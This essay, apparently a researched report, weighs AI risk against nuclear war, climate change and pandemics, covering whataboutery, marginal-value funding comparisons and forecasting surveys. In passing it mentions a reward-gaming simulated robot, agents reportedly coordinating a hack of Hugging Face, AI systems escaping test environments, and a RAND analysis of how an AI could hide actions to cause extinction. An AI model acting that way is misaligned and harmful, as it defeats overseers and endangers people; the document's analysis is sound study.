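A red herring is an irrelevant topic that distracts people from the question they were discussing. O'Connell holds that, to the extent that whataboutery is a fallacy, it is a red herring, while Bowell thinks it can be any of several fallacies. Suppose a committee asks whether a new AI model could help someone design a pathogen, and the witness talks about how much electricity data centers use, without claiming that this is worse than a pandemic. The witness's mistake is leaving the question unanswered. An executive who responds to a question about biased hiring software with a speech about superintelligence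 makes the same mistake.

### Russell on "whataboutery"

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls learning the word "whataboutery" from an adviser to a British politician. Whatever the politician spoke about, someone in the audience would ask, "What about the plight of the Palestinians?" Russell discusses whataboutery as a way to deflect from the risks of AI rather than deny them.

His AI example, however, is the question "What about the benefits of AI?", which is not about another danger. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had complained that gloomy predictions often leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Mark Zuckerberg had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars.

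Russell replies that if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have a reason to develop it, so there would be no danger to discuss. He adds that if people fail to control the risks, there will be no benefits. He compares AI to nuclear power, which several countries abandoned or decided to phase out after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. He writes that since 1990, new nuclear plants have come into service at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl.

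These replies work against Zuckerberg's suggestion that people who mention risks are against AI. But the claim of "no benefits" is too strong, since nuclear plants still produced electricity after all three accidents. The benefits of AI also matter when someone proposes to slow its development.

Russell's replies do not answer the argument that other dangers matter more than AI risk. He can say that anyone who wants the benefits of AI should care about safety, because those benefits depend on controlling its risks. Preventing a nuclear war or cutting carbon emissions depends much less on making AI safe.

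### What the label leaves open

The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that naming fallacies helps much in real disputes. In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, he summarizes a dilemma that he and two colleagues published in 2015. If a fallacy is strictly a deduction whose conclusion does not follow from its premises, there are very few real examples, but a definition loose enough to cover what people actually say also covers many reasonable arguments.

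Few published critics make the other-dangers argument as crudely as the two-line version. Dihal (2020) reviewed Russell's book in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* She judged superintelligence within our children's lifetime a lower risk than those children having to survive catastrophic global warming or a world war. She also thought that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about problems such as algorithmic injustice, though she agreed that "a few" brilliant people should work on superintelligence. Her ranking, made almost three years before ChatGPT, may be wrong, but her argument is not fallacious.

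Defenders of AI risk concern can be too quick to call an objection whataboutism. Justice Everywhere's *‘Whataboutism’ about justice* notes that people often bring up whataboutism just to discredit an objection. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists common replies to the distraction claim, and one is just the word "Whataboutism." That reply doesn't identify a false premise or a bad inference, so a critic couldn't learn anything from it.

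### Repairing the argument

People leave out obvious premises all the time. Someone who says "we can't go on vacation, the roof is leaking" means that the family can afford only one of the two, and nobody would accuse them of a fallacy. A person who says that other dangers matter more than AI may be leaving out premises in the same way. With those premises stated, the argument runs:

1. Work on danger A and work on danger B draw on the same resource.
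2. That resource is limited.
3. Someone can move it from A to B.
4. The next unit of it would do more good on B than on A.
5. Therefore, the next unit should go to B.

This version assumes that resources should go wherever they do the most good. Some people, such as a detective whose job is to investigate fraud, have duties that override that principle. But it is a reasonable starting point for a funder or a government setting priorities.

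The repaired argument does not include the claim that B is worse than A. The size of a danger matters only because it affects how much good the next unit of a resource can do. The conclusion is also weaker than "A does not deserve attention", since it concerns only that one unit.

Each premise can be false. Some work helps with both dangers, in which case there is no need to choose. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that regulating present harms may also reduce existential risk from AI, but they accept that the two goals can conflict. For example, a company might spend heavily on removing biased and toxic material from its training data, which under some models of existential risk would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

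As examples of the limited resource, the forum post says that lawyers who concentrate on a bill about existential risk may leave out provisions on present harms, and that a politician has little time for either. These examples are plausible, but the post gives no case in which this happened. It also argues that extinction could itself result from discriminatory decisions and other familiar harms. If so, some of the lawyers' work on present harms would also reduce existential risk, and the conflict would be smaller than the post suggests.

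Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, that curbing human recklessness and malice would leave little need to study AI takeover. They ask its defenders to show why people should not do both, and note that any claim that both would cost too much "would need to be substantiated". That is fair, but the claim that "we can do both" needs evidence too. Price and Connelly were right that people can worry about two things at once, but that doesn't mean a small agency can afford two teams.

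Resources can also be hard to move. The mathematicians whom Gowers wants to recruit for AI safety could not easily become climate negotiators, and a donor who funds AI research may refuse to pay for vaccines. Even when resources can be moved, someone has to show that the next dollar or hour would do more good if spent on the other danger.

### Taking the charitable reading first

Before calling an argument a fallacy, it makes sense to ask whether the speaker had these premises in mind, as Bowell does with the message about guns. If the listener meant that the government should not regulate vaping until it regulated guns, the argument was poor. But Bowell considers that reading uncharitable, since the listener may only have been complaining that Trump had done so little about guns.

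Complaints like that can be sound without any of the repaired premises, because they don't ask anyone to give up anything. Bowell's main example is a column by the journalist Owen Jones from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones pointed out that the coronavirus had killed just over 3,000 people, while air pollution kills seven million every year, and asked why governments were not treating the climate crisis with the same urgency. He called urgent action against the virus necessary and used it as proof that governments can act quickly when they want to, so the column resembles a case of relative privation only at the start. A critic of AI companies could similarly argue that if governments can hold a summit on extinction, they can hold one on biased algorithms.

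One way to find out what a speaker means is to ask whether they would still object to work on AI risk if it took nothing away from the other danger. Someone who answers no is making a claim about priorities and probably has the missing premises in mind. Someone who answers yes needs a different objection, perhaps that an AI catastrophe is impossible. If their only reason is that the other danger is worse, they have committed the fallacy.

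The repaired argument can be turned into questions for any version of the other-dangers argument:

- What does the speaker want less of, and what do they want more of?
- Who would make that decision, and do both kinds of work use the same money, staff or time?
- Is the supply fixed, or could more come from somewhere else?
- Could the people or money now working on one danger be useful against the other?
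- What evidence is there that the next unit would do more good there?
- Would the speaker accept the same reasoning if someone used it against their own cause?

### Three examples

Someone who says "Climate change is already killing people, so stop talking about AI" is starting from a true premise, and presumably wants more talk about the climate. An editor with one free page does have to choose between the two subjects. But a country doesn't have a fixed amount of conversation about disasters, and extra talk about the climate could replace talk about sports or celebrities. People may have a limited capacity for worry, but that is a question for experiments. Even if they do, the speaker would still have to show that another article about the climate would do more good than another about AI.

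The argument also gives bad results when applied to other causes. Nuclear weapons have not killed anyone in war since 1945, so a rule that deaths already happening come first would end most discussion of nuclear war. It would also have ruled out the warnings of climate scientists in the 1980s, which were mainly about harm decades away. A better version would tell an editor with one page left this week that readers have already seen five articles about AI and that the editor has printed nothing about the floods.

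"This agency has ten analysts and should assign them to nuclear risk" is a claim about allocation. It may be wrong, but it isn't a fallacy. The director has ten analysts to assign this year, and an analyst who spends the day on nuclear risk cannot spend it on AI. The speaker does not need to claim that nuclear war is the greater danger.

To defend the claim that all ten analysts should work on nuclear risk, the speaker would have to show that they have the right skills, since someone who evaluates AI models may know little about warheads. The speaker would also need evidence about all ten positions, because moving one analyst to nuclear risk might clearly help, while moving the last one might leave nobody in the agency who understands AI. If several other agencies already study nuclear risk and none studies AI, the director might do more good by moving analysts to AI instead. The legislature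 could also fund an eleventh analyst, even though the director cannot hire one.

The forum post's list of common replies includes a question about what could be more harmful than the end of the human species. Defenders of AI risk concern who argue that present harms can wait because nothing is worse than extinction are using the same bare argument as their critics, and it fails for the same reason. Extinction may be the worst outcome, but that doesn't show that the next hour or dollar should go toward preventing it. Much of the work on present harms is also done by different people. A prosecutor who stops pursuing deepfake scams won't start doing alignment research, and the victims will lose their money in the meantime. The same argument would justify delaying cancer treatment and earthquake relief, which few people who make it would accept.

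The same list contains a better reply, that laws already cover present harms while few rules address extinction. It appeals to neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives for its size, which is at least relevant to how lawmakers should spend any additional time. A critic can answer with facts, for instance by showing that nobody enforces the laws against deepfakes or that legislators have since passed rules on catastrophic risk.

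## How can two dangers be compared when money and attention are limited?

The repaired form of the other-dangers argument depends on the claim that the next dollar or hour would do more good against the other danger. The good done by the next unit of a resource is its marginal value. The size of a danger is a poor guide to marginal value, because people take the best opportunities first and leave the less effective ones for later money. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the example of mass immunization for children. Vaccines work extremely well, but governments and several large foundations already pay for them, so a new donor can probably do more good elsewhere.

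### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for such comparisons around 2013, at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, later gave it exact definitions. It divides the good done per extra dollar into three factors:

- Importance is the good that comes from solving a given percentage of the problem.
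- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar provides.

Multiplying them gives the marginal value:

> good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way between the second and third fractions, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving 1 percent of a problem saves 1,000 lives, a 1 percent larger budget solves 0.1 percent of it, and $1 million makes the budget 1 percent larger. The $1 million then saves 100 lives.

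Neglectedness in this sense depends only on a field's current budget. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million budget by 10 percent and a $1 billion budget by 0.1 percent.

Importance depends on what a person values. 80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations. In its scoring table, it values cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percent about as highly as ending extreme poverty, though it calls such conversions extremely uncertain. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could use the same formula and rank poverty well above extinction risk.

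### A smaller danger that should get the next dollar

In an invented example, danger A has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the world spends $10 billion a year to prevent it. Danger B has a 1 percent chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, and the world spends $500 million a year to prevent it. Each doubling of spending cuts either risk by a tenth. A donor has an extra $100 million.

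If the money goes to A, A's budget rises from $10 billion to $10.1 billion, which is about 0.014 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1.01). A full doubling would lower A's risk by 0.2 percentage points, so the donation would lower it by about 0.003 percentage points.

If the money goes to B, B's budget rises from $500 million to $600 million, or about 0.263 of a doubling. A full doubling would lower B's risk by 0.1 percentage points, so the donation lowers it by about 0.026 points. Although B is half as likely as A to cause a catastrophe, the donation lowers B's risk about nine times as much as it would lower A's. If either catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the donation would save about 2.1 million lives in expectation if it went to B and 230,000 if it went to A.

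This result assumes that the two dangers are equally tractable. If doubling the spending on B cut its risk by only 1 percent, the donation would lower B's risk by 0.0026 percentage points, slightly less than it would lower A's. The donation would do more against A whenever a doubling cut B's risk by less than about 1.1 percent, which could easily be true of a real problem. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources might solve 10 to 100 percent of an easy problem but only another 1 percent of one where progress is slow.

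The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability differs less between problems than people suppose, as long as each doubling of resources produces similar progress. But a hundredfold range is more than enough to reverse the ranking in the example, since B ranks below A if it is about nine times less tractable.

80,000 Hours would consider even the original ninefold lead close. On its scale, two extra points mean ten times the impact, and it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a hundredfold. A ninefold lead is just under two points. Anyone who uses the framework to argue that the next dollar should go to reducing AI risk, or to preventing nuclear war, should expect errors of that size.

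The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. A small budget can indeed partly reflect low tractability, and a donor who looked only at the budget would then be misled. 80,000 Hours itself uses the example of aging, which plays a part in almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but has only a few institutes working on its causes. One reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

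### What the world spends on each danger

Real budgets are harder to compare than hypothetical ones because each source counts different things. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the grantmakers that fund AI safety. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* estimates what donors and the US government spend on reducing nuclear risk. For pandemics, the OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* covers mostly rich countries. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) tracks climate investment worldwide.

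| Danger | Spending | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026, up from about $0.57 billion in 2025 | Grants from foundations and other donors, without AI companies' own safety work or government budgets |
| Nuclear war | About $45 million a year | Philanthropy worldwide |
| Nuclear war | About $2.3 billion a year | The US federal budget for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction |
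| Pandemics | $101 per person in OECD countries in 2023 | Prevention, preparedness and response, including some immunization, disease surveillance and national laboratories |
| Climate change | About $2.1 trillion in 2025 | Public and private investment, including electric cars and heat pumps that households buy |

The totals for AI are sums of Manifund's rows. They count some money twice because some funders give through others. Several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses, including the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 1.

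More than half of the 2026 total comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. If each doubling buys the same progress, a dollar added to a budget six times as large does about a sixth as much good. Coefficient Giving reasonably answers that AI could transform the world within a few years and that new organizations need time to hire and plan. The danger may therefore have grown along with the budget, but AI safety is much less neglected than it was two years ago.

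By these figures, donors now give about 40 times as much to AI safety as to preventing nuclear war. An extra $100 million would more than triple nuclear philanthropy but add only about 5 percent to AI safety grants. But if we also count the US government's $2.3 billion on the nuclear side, the same $100 million would add only about 4 percent there, and the two fields look about equally neglected. Governments and companies also fund AI safety, so a full count would make it look less neglected than it does in this comparison.

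The nuclear figure a donor should use depends on whether private and public money pay for the same work. Longview Philanthropy, which raises money for nuclear grants, says donors fund work that governments cannot or will not do, such as unofficial talks between rival powers. If that is right, the $45 million is the better figure. The United States also plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the next decade. People who think deterrence prevents nuclear war would count some of that as prevention, while people who think new weapons make war more likely would count it as part of the danger.

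80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a post about a 2023 poll, gave neglectedness as one explanation for why the organization's priorities differed from the public's worries. That explanation was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A donor choosing between AI and nuclear war today could reasonably cite neglectedness as a reason to fund work on preventing nuclear war.

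Pandemic preparedness can look well funded or badly neglected, depending on which spending is counted. Americans spent more than $90 billion on it in 2023, or $279 per person, the most of any country in the OECD's data. Low-income countries spent less than $4 per person in 2022. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) found that funding for shared global defenses was still far short of the $15 billion a year the panel had recommended in 2021. The report cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. By that estimate, spending $15 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented just over 2 percent of the losses.

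Biosecurity, which includes defenses against engineered pathogens, is a much smaller field. Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to it by September 2026, up from $30 million in all of 2024. A fair comparison has to use the same definition for the danger and the budget, so the danger from every possible pandemic can't be compared with a budget that includes only biosecurity grants.

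Climate change has by far the largest budget, but the figure includes many purchases that people might have made anyway. Households invested $332 billion in 2024, including money spent on electric cars by people who chose them only because they were cheaper to run. Climate Policy Initiative says annual investment must reach at least $6.2 trillion by 2035, so much work remains, but an extra $100 million would increase the present total by only about 0.005 percent. A donor to climate work would therefore need to find an unusually good project, perhaps a neglected policy that could redirect much larger sums.

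### Why some resources do not transfer

An extra dollar and an extra worker may do the most good in different fields. Coefficient Giving says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its growth depends mainly on staff time. Nuclear risk reduction seems to be shorter of money. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a group of funders received nearly 500 applications in its first round and awarded $5.4 million, although the promising proposals totaled more than $68 million. Both organizations have an interest in describing their fields as short of resources, but their accounts suggest that a donor could reasonably fund nuclear risk reduction while a machine learning engineer worked on AI safety.

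Much of the work also requires years of specialized training. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced $300,000 for estimates of China's stocks of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that go into warheads, and $400,000 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study whether new technology can detect nuclear warheads in orbit. Few AI researchers could take over either project.

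Some people move between AI and nuclear policy. Matthew Gentzel, who helps run Longview's nuclear fund, used to be a policy researcher at OpenAI. Carnegie is paying for a program that brings experts from the two fields together. Knowing how governments make decisions about weapons is useful in both.

For someone choosing a career, personal fit can matter more than which danger they work on. 80,000 Hours gives up to four points for personal fit, which means an exceptional candidate could do a hundred times as much good as someone with no relevant skills or motivation. That would outweigh B's ninefold lead in the invented example. A talented arms control negotiator should probably stay in arms control even if AI is the greater danger and receives less money.

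### Why a portfolio can beat a single top priority

A large funder has good reason to divide its money among several dangers. In the invented example, an extra dollar does more good on B than on A at first, but this advantage shrinks as B's budget grows and is gone by the time B receives $5 billion a year. A donor with $100 million should give all of it to B, but a government with $20 billion should fund both.

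Uncertainty is another reason to split money among several causes. If the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a funder who puts everything into the cause that looks best could waste the whole budget on one mistake. Small grants to other causes also help a funder learn whether its estimates are right. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group spread out over several problems, with each person working where they have the greatest advantage over the others.

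A portfolio can still be very lopsided. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that about 86 percent went to AI and 7 percent to biological risks. In 2026 the fund added a climate change round worth $2 million to $4 million.

The case for diversifying is weaker for small donors. A person with $1,000 cannot change the marginal value of work on any danger, so dividing the money among five charities does less good than giving it all to the best one, if the person can identify it. The question "AI or nuclear war?" is therefore more useful for someone choosing a charity or a career than for a government, which can and should work on both.

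### How unlikely must a catastrophe be before people can ignore it?

Some people who argue that other dangers matter more say AI risk is so unlikely that it should be ignored altogether. Price (2024), who had criticized *Nature*'s editorial with Connelly in 2023, set out a principle against this in *Big bang, low bar*: the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

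One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for at most one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

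An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, so Price looks for a stricter standard in commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day. About three serious accidents a year would be roughly one for every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

The comparison is weakened by AI risk's lack of a natural unit like the flight in aviation. One in 10 million could mean the risk per year, per century or per new model. But the choice of unit hardly affects the conclusion if the estimates in the public debate are anywhere near right, since the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey is 500,000 times as high as one in 10 million.

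Price also argues that the two sides do not have the same burden of proof. Emergency rooms check many patients with chest pain for a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person. If dismissing AI risk could lead to human extinction, the people who dismiss it need to be extremely sure. Price asks whether they have considered how likely they are to be wrong.

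This is a good answer to someone who wants no work on AI risk at all, but it is much less useful for choosing between dangers, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics also pass Price's test. Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. If AI could speed up medical research, people would die because of a long and unnecessary pause. Governments should therefore need less evidence to fund a study of AI risk than to halt the technology. Price accepts that money and time are limited, and recommends that people work on the short-term and long-term risks of AI together.

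### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an enormous reward. You don't believe the promise, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until, multiplied by its tiny probability, it is worth more than the wallet. Richards and colleagues raised a similar objection by comparing concern about extinction to Pascal's wager. If tiny probabilities count, Price's principle seems to forbid almost any activity for which someone can invent a terrible enough outcome.

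Price calls this a reasonable point and replies that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

The reply works only if those claims deserve some trust, and many skeptics deny that they do. It also leaves out a different probability, the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe. In the invented example, danger B has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but a $1,000 gift lowers that risk by only about one in 350 million. This does not make the gift a mugging, because 100,000 such gifts add up to the effect of $100 million, just as single votes add up to an election result. The same is true of a small gift toward preventing nuclear war, so tiny probabilities of this kind are no reason to prioritize one of these dangers over the other.

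### If the arguments for AI catastrophe are weak

Skeptics have a stronger case if they dispute the numbers that go into the formula. If an AI catastrophe is much less likely than those worried about it claim, or if work to prevent it does little good, other causes deserve a larger share of money and attention. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the likelihood in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines one of the main arguments that AI poses a catastrophic risk, set out in detail by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

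Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so. He also argues that building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look good enough to use, that some badly aligned agents will seek power over people, and that humanity will eventually lose control permanently. He bases this partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to seek things such as power, money and survival.

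Thorstad points out that even if power would help many agents, it doesn't follow that many will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone making the argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack any such restraint.

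Thorstad doubts that known training failures show this. In one, a simulated robot that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. But that robot was a very simple system, and language models understand far more about what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

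That test is weak evidence, because a system can answer correctly in a conversation and still behave badly during a long task. Coefficient Giving mentions, for example, that OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Thorstad also criticizes a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They studied a simple model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. An agent that shuts down can reach only one state from then on, while one that keeps running can reach many. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states therefore favor the agent that keeps running.

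In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most arrangements of rewards favor entering it. By the same reasoning, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, we can learn little about what a trained system will do by counting arrangements of rewards. Thorstad notes that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her cross the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

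If he is right, the leading arguments for expecting a catastrophe from power-seeking AI are incomplete. He concludes that such doubts may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes by comparison. But an incomplete argument can still have a true conclusion, and his objections do not address the risk that people will use AI to design a pathogen. In the invented example, B's probability would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent before the next dollar would be better spent on A.

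Thorstad and Price disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks the unprecedented political concern about AI needs an equally strong argument to support it, whereas Price puts the burden on those who want to dismiss the risk. Both can be partly right, because a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to justify research, but expensive commitments should depend on how likely the danger is and whether the money would reduce it.

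There is little evidence about whether spending money on a danger would reduce it. Coefficient Giving reports how much it spends and calls the dollar figures a proxy for the opportunities it finds, but it doesn't estimate how much risk its grants have removed. Nuclear risk reduction has a better record. Longview Philanthropy credits donors with developing the idea behind a US program that achieved the largest verified reduction in nuclear arsenals in history, but nobody can measure how many wars the program prevented.

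The skeptic doesn't have to be completely right on either point, because the formula multiplies the factors. If danger B is a third as likely as its advocates think and also a third as tractable, these two corrections roughly cancel its ninefold lead.

### How much is a safer century worth?

In earlier work, Thorstad questioned whether reducing existential risk is as valuable as many of its advocates believe. These advocates often point to the huge number of people who could live in the future. But if the risk of extinction stays high in every century, surviving this one does not make a long future likely.

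Suppose that each century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. The expected number of centuries humanity survives is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. Removing all the risk from this century would raise the total to 5, a gain of one century. If the risk were only 1 percent per century, removing this century's risk would raise the total from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one. In this model, believing that the risk per century is higher does not make removing one century's risk more valuable.

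The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in each later one. Removing this century's risk raises the expected length of the future from 800 centuries to 1,000. People who argue from the size of the future that AI should come first therefore need a reason to think later centuries will be much safer.

The argument matters less to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since the deaths of eight billion people would be terrible however long the future might have been. It applies equally to extinction from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI. If it succeeds, it most favors causes whose value does not depend on a long future, such as fighting malaria and poverty.

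## Is AI a smaller danger than nuclear war, climate change or pandemics?

Nobody has exact probabilities for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or AI, and expert estimates of the same danger can differ by a factor of ten or more. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with good track records thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Whether AI is the smaller danger therefore depends on which outcome the speaker means, and also on the date.

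### What people know about each danger

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the record consists mostly of near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, forecasters in the tournament struggled to turn that record into a probability. Most started from a base rate of zero for a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people. Some then used the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in *n* years has an annual probability below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

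For the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, the rule gives an upper limit of 3.9 percent a year. At that rate a catastrophe before 2100 would be about 95 percent likely, so the record rules out very little. Other forecasters listed the near misses and guessed how close each had come to war, a method one team admitted was "very subjective".

Researchers know more about what a nuclear war would do, though they disagree about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a University of Cambridge review, cites a model in which a war between India and Pakistan kills more than 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion. A rival team's model produces less soot and much milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

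The evidence of damage already done is strongest for climate change, and scientists can project its near future fairly well. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organization RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) call a rise of 2°C likely. They think such a rise would be catastrophic for some regions but not for the world, and they put the chance of more than 4°C below 1 percent.

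The extreme cases of climate change are less certain. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) warns that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which scientists expect the Earth's natural systems to remain stable. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model in which very high levels of carbon dioxide break up low clouds and add another 8°C of warming. He also reports that Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who have studied extinction, think the direct risk from climate change is very low, while other researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

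The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90 percent of the people living there. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself cause human extinction. An engineered pathogen could be worse than anything in nature, but Willis and colleagues found little evidence for judging how likely one is.

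In 2024, researchers found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling of the danger from AI. In the summer of 2026, AI systems escaped from test environments, which showed that developers can lose control of a system, at least briefly. But the claim that such a loss of control could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths still rests on argument and expert judgment.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, tried to work through that step in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team ignored the question of whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They considered three means:

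- Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. The world has about 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all its farmland, and people live in too many places.
- A combination of pathogens probably could approach 100 percent lethality, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.
- Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would. The AI would have to arrange their production without anyone stopping it.

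Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to adopt it as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. None of the scenarios they examined could happen by accident. Their analysis is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI could easily cause extinction. However, it covers only known methods and leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

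Good evidence makes an estimate of a danger more reliable without making the danger bigger. Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability." Ranking the dangers by how well researchers can document them would put climate change first and AI last, but it wouldn't show which danger is biggest.

### Ord's figures from 2020

The best-known comparison comes from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years:

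| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential dangers together | 1 in 6 |

By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. That category includes outcomes that people survive, and he intended the estimates only to give the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork. He adds that a 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes produced a similar total, a 19 percent chance of extinction by 2100. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the survey's participants also lacked evidence.

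### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics and economics over periods of up to two years. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts.

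Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organizers paid participants partly for predicting what other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

The median forecasts for AI and nuclear war, in percent, were:

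| Outcome and group | AI by 2030 | Nuclear by 2030 | AI by 2050 | Nuclear by 2050 | AI by 2100 | Nuclear by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.83 | 2.13 | 4 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 | 12 | 8 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.074 |
| Extinction, experts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.55 |

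Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but that AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about a fiftieth of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, while for AI the ratio was more than a sixth. Many forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands. An AI trying to kill everyone could search for people in those places.

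The experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of both outcomes by 2100. But the AI figures come from about 30 AI experts and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear experts, so the comparison is partly between two professions. This may matter less than it seems, because 45 experts from other fields gave the same 8 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear experts did.

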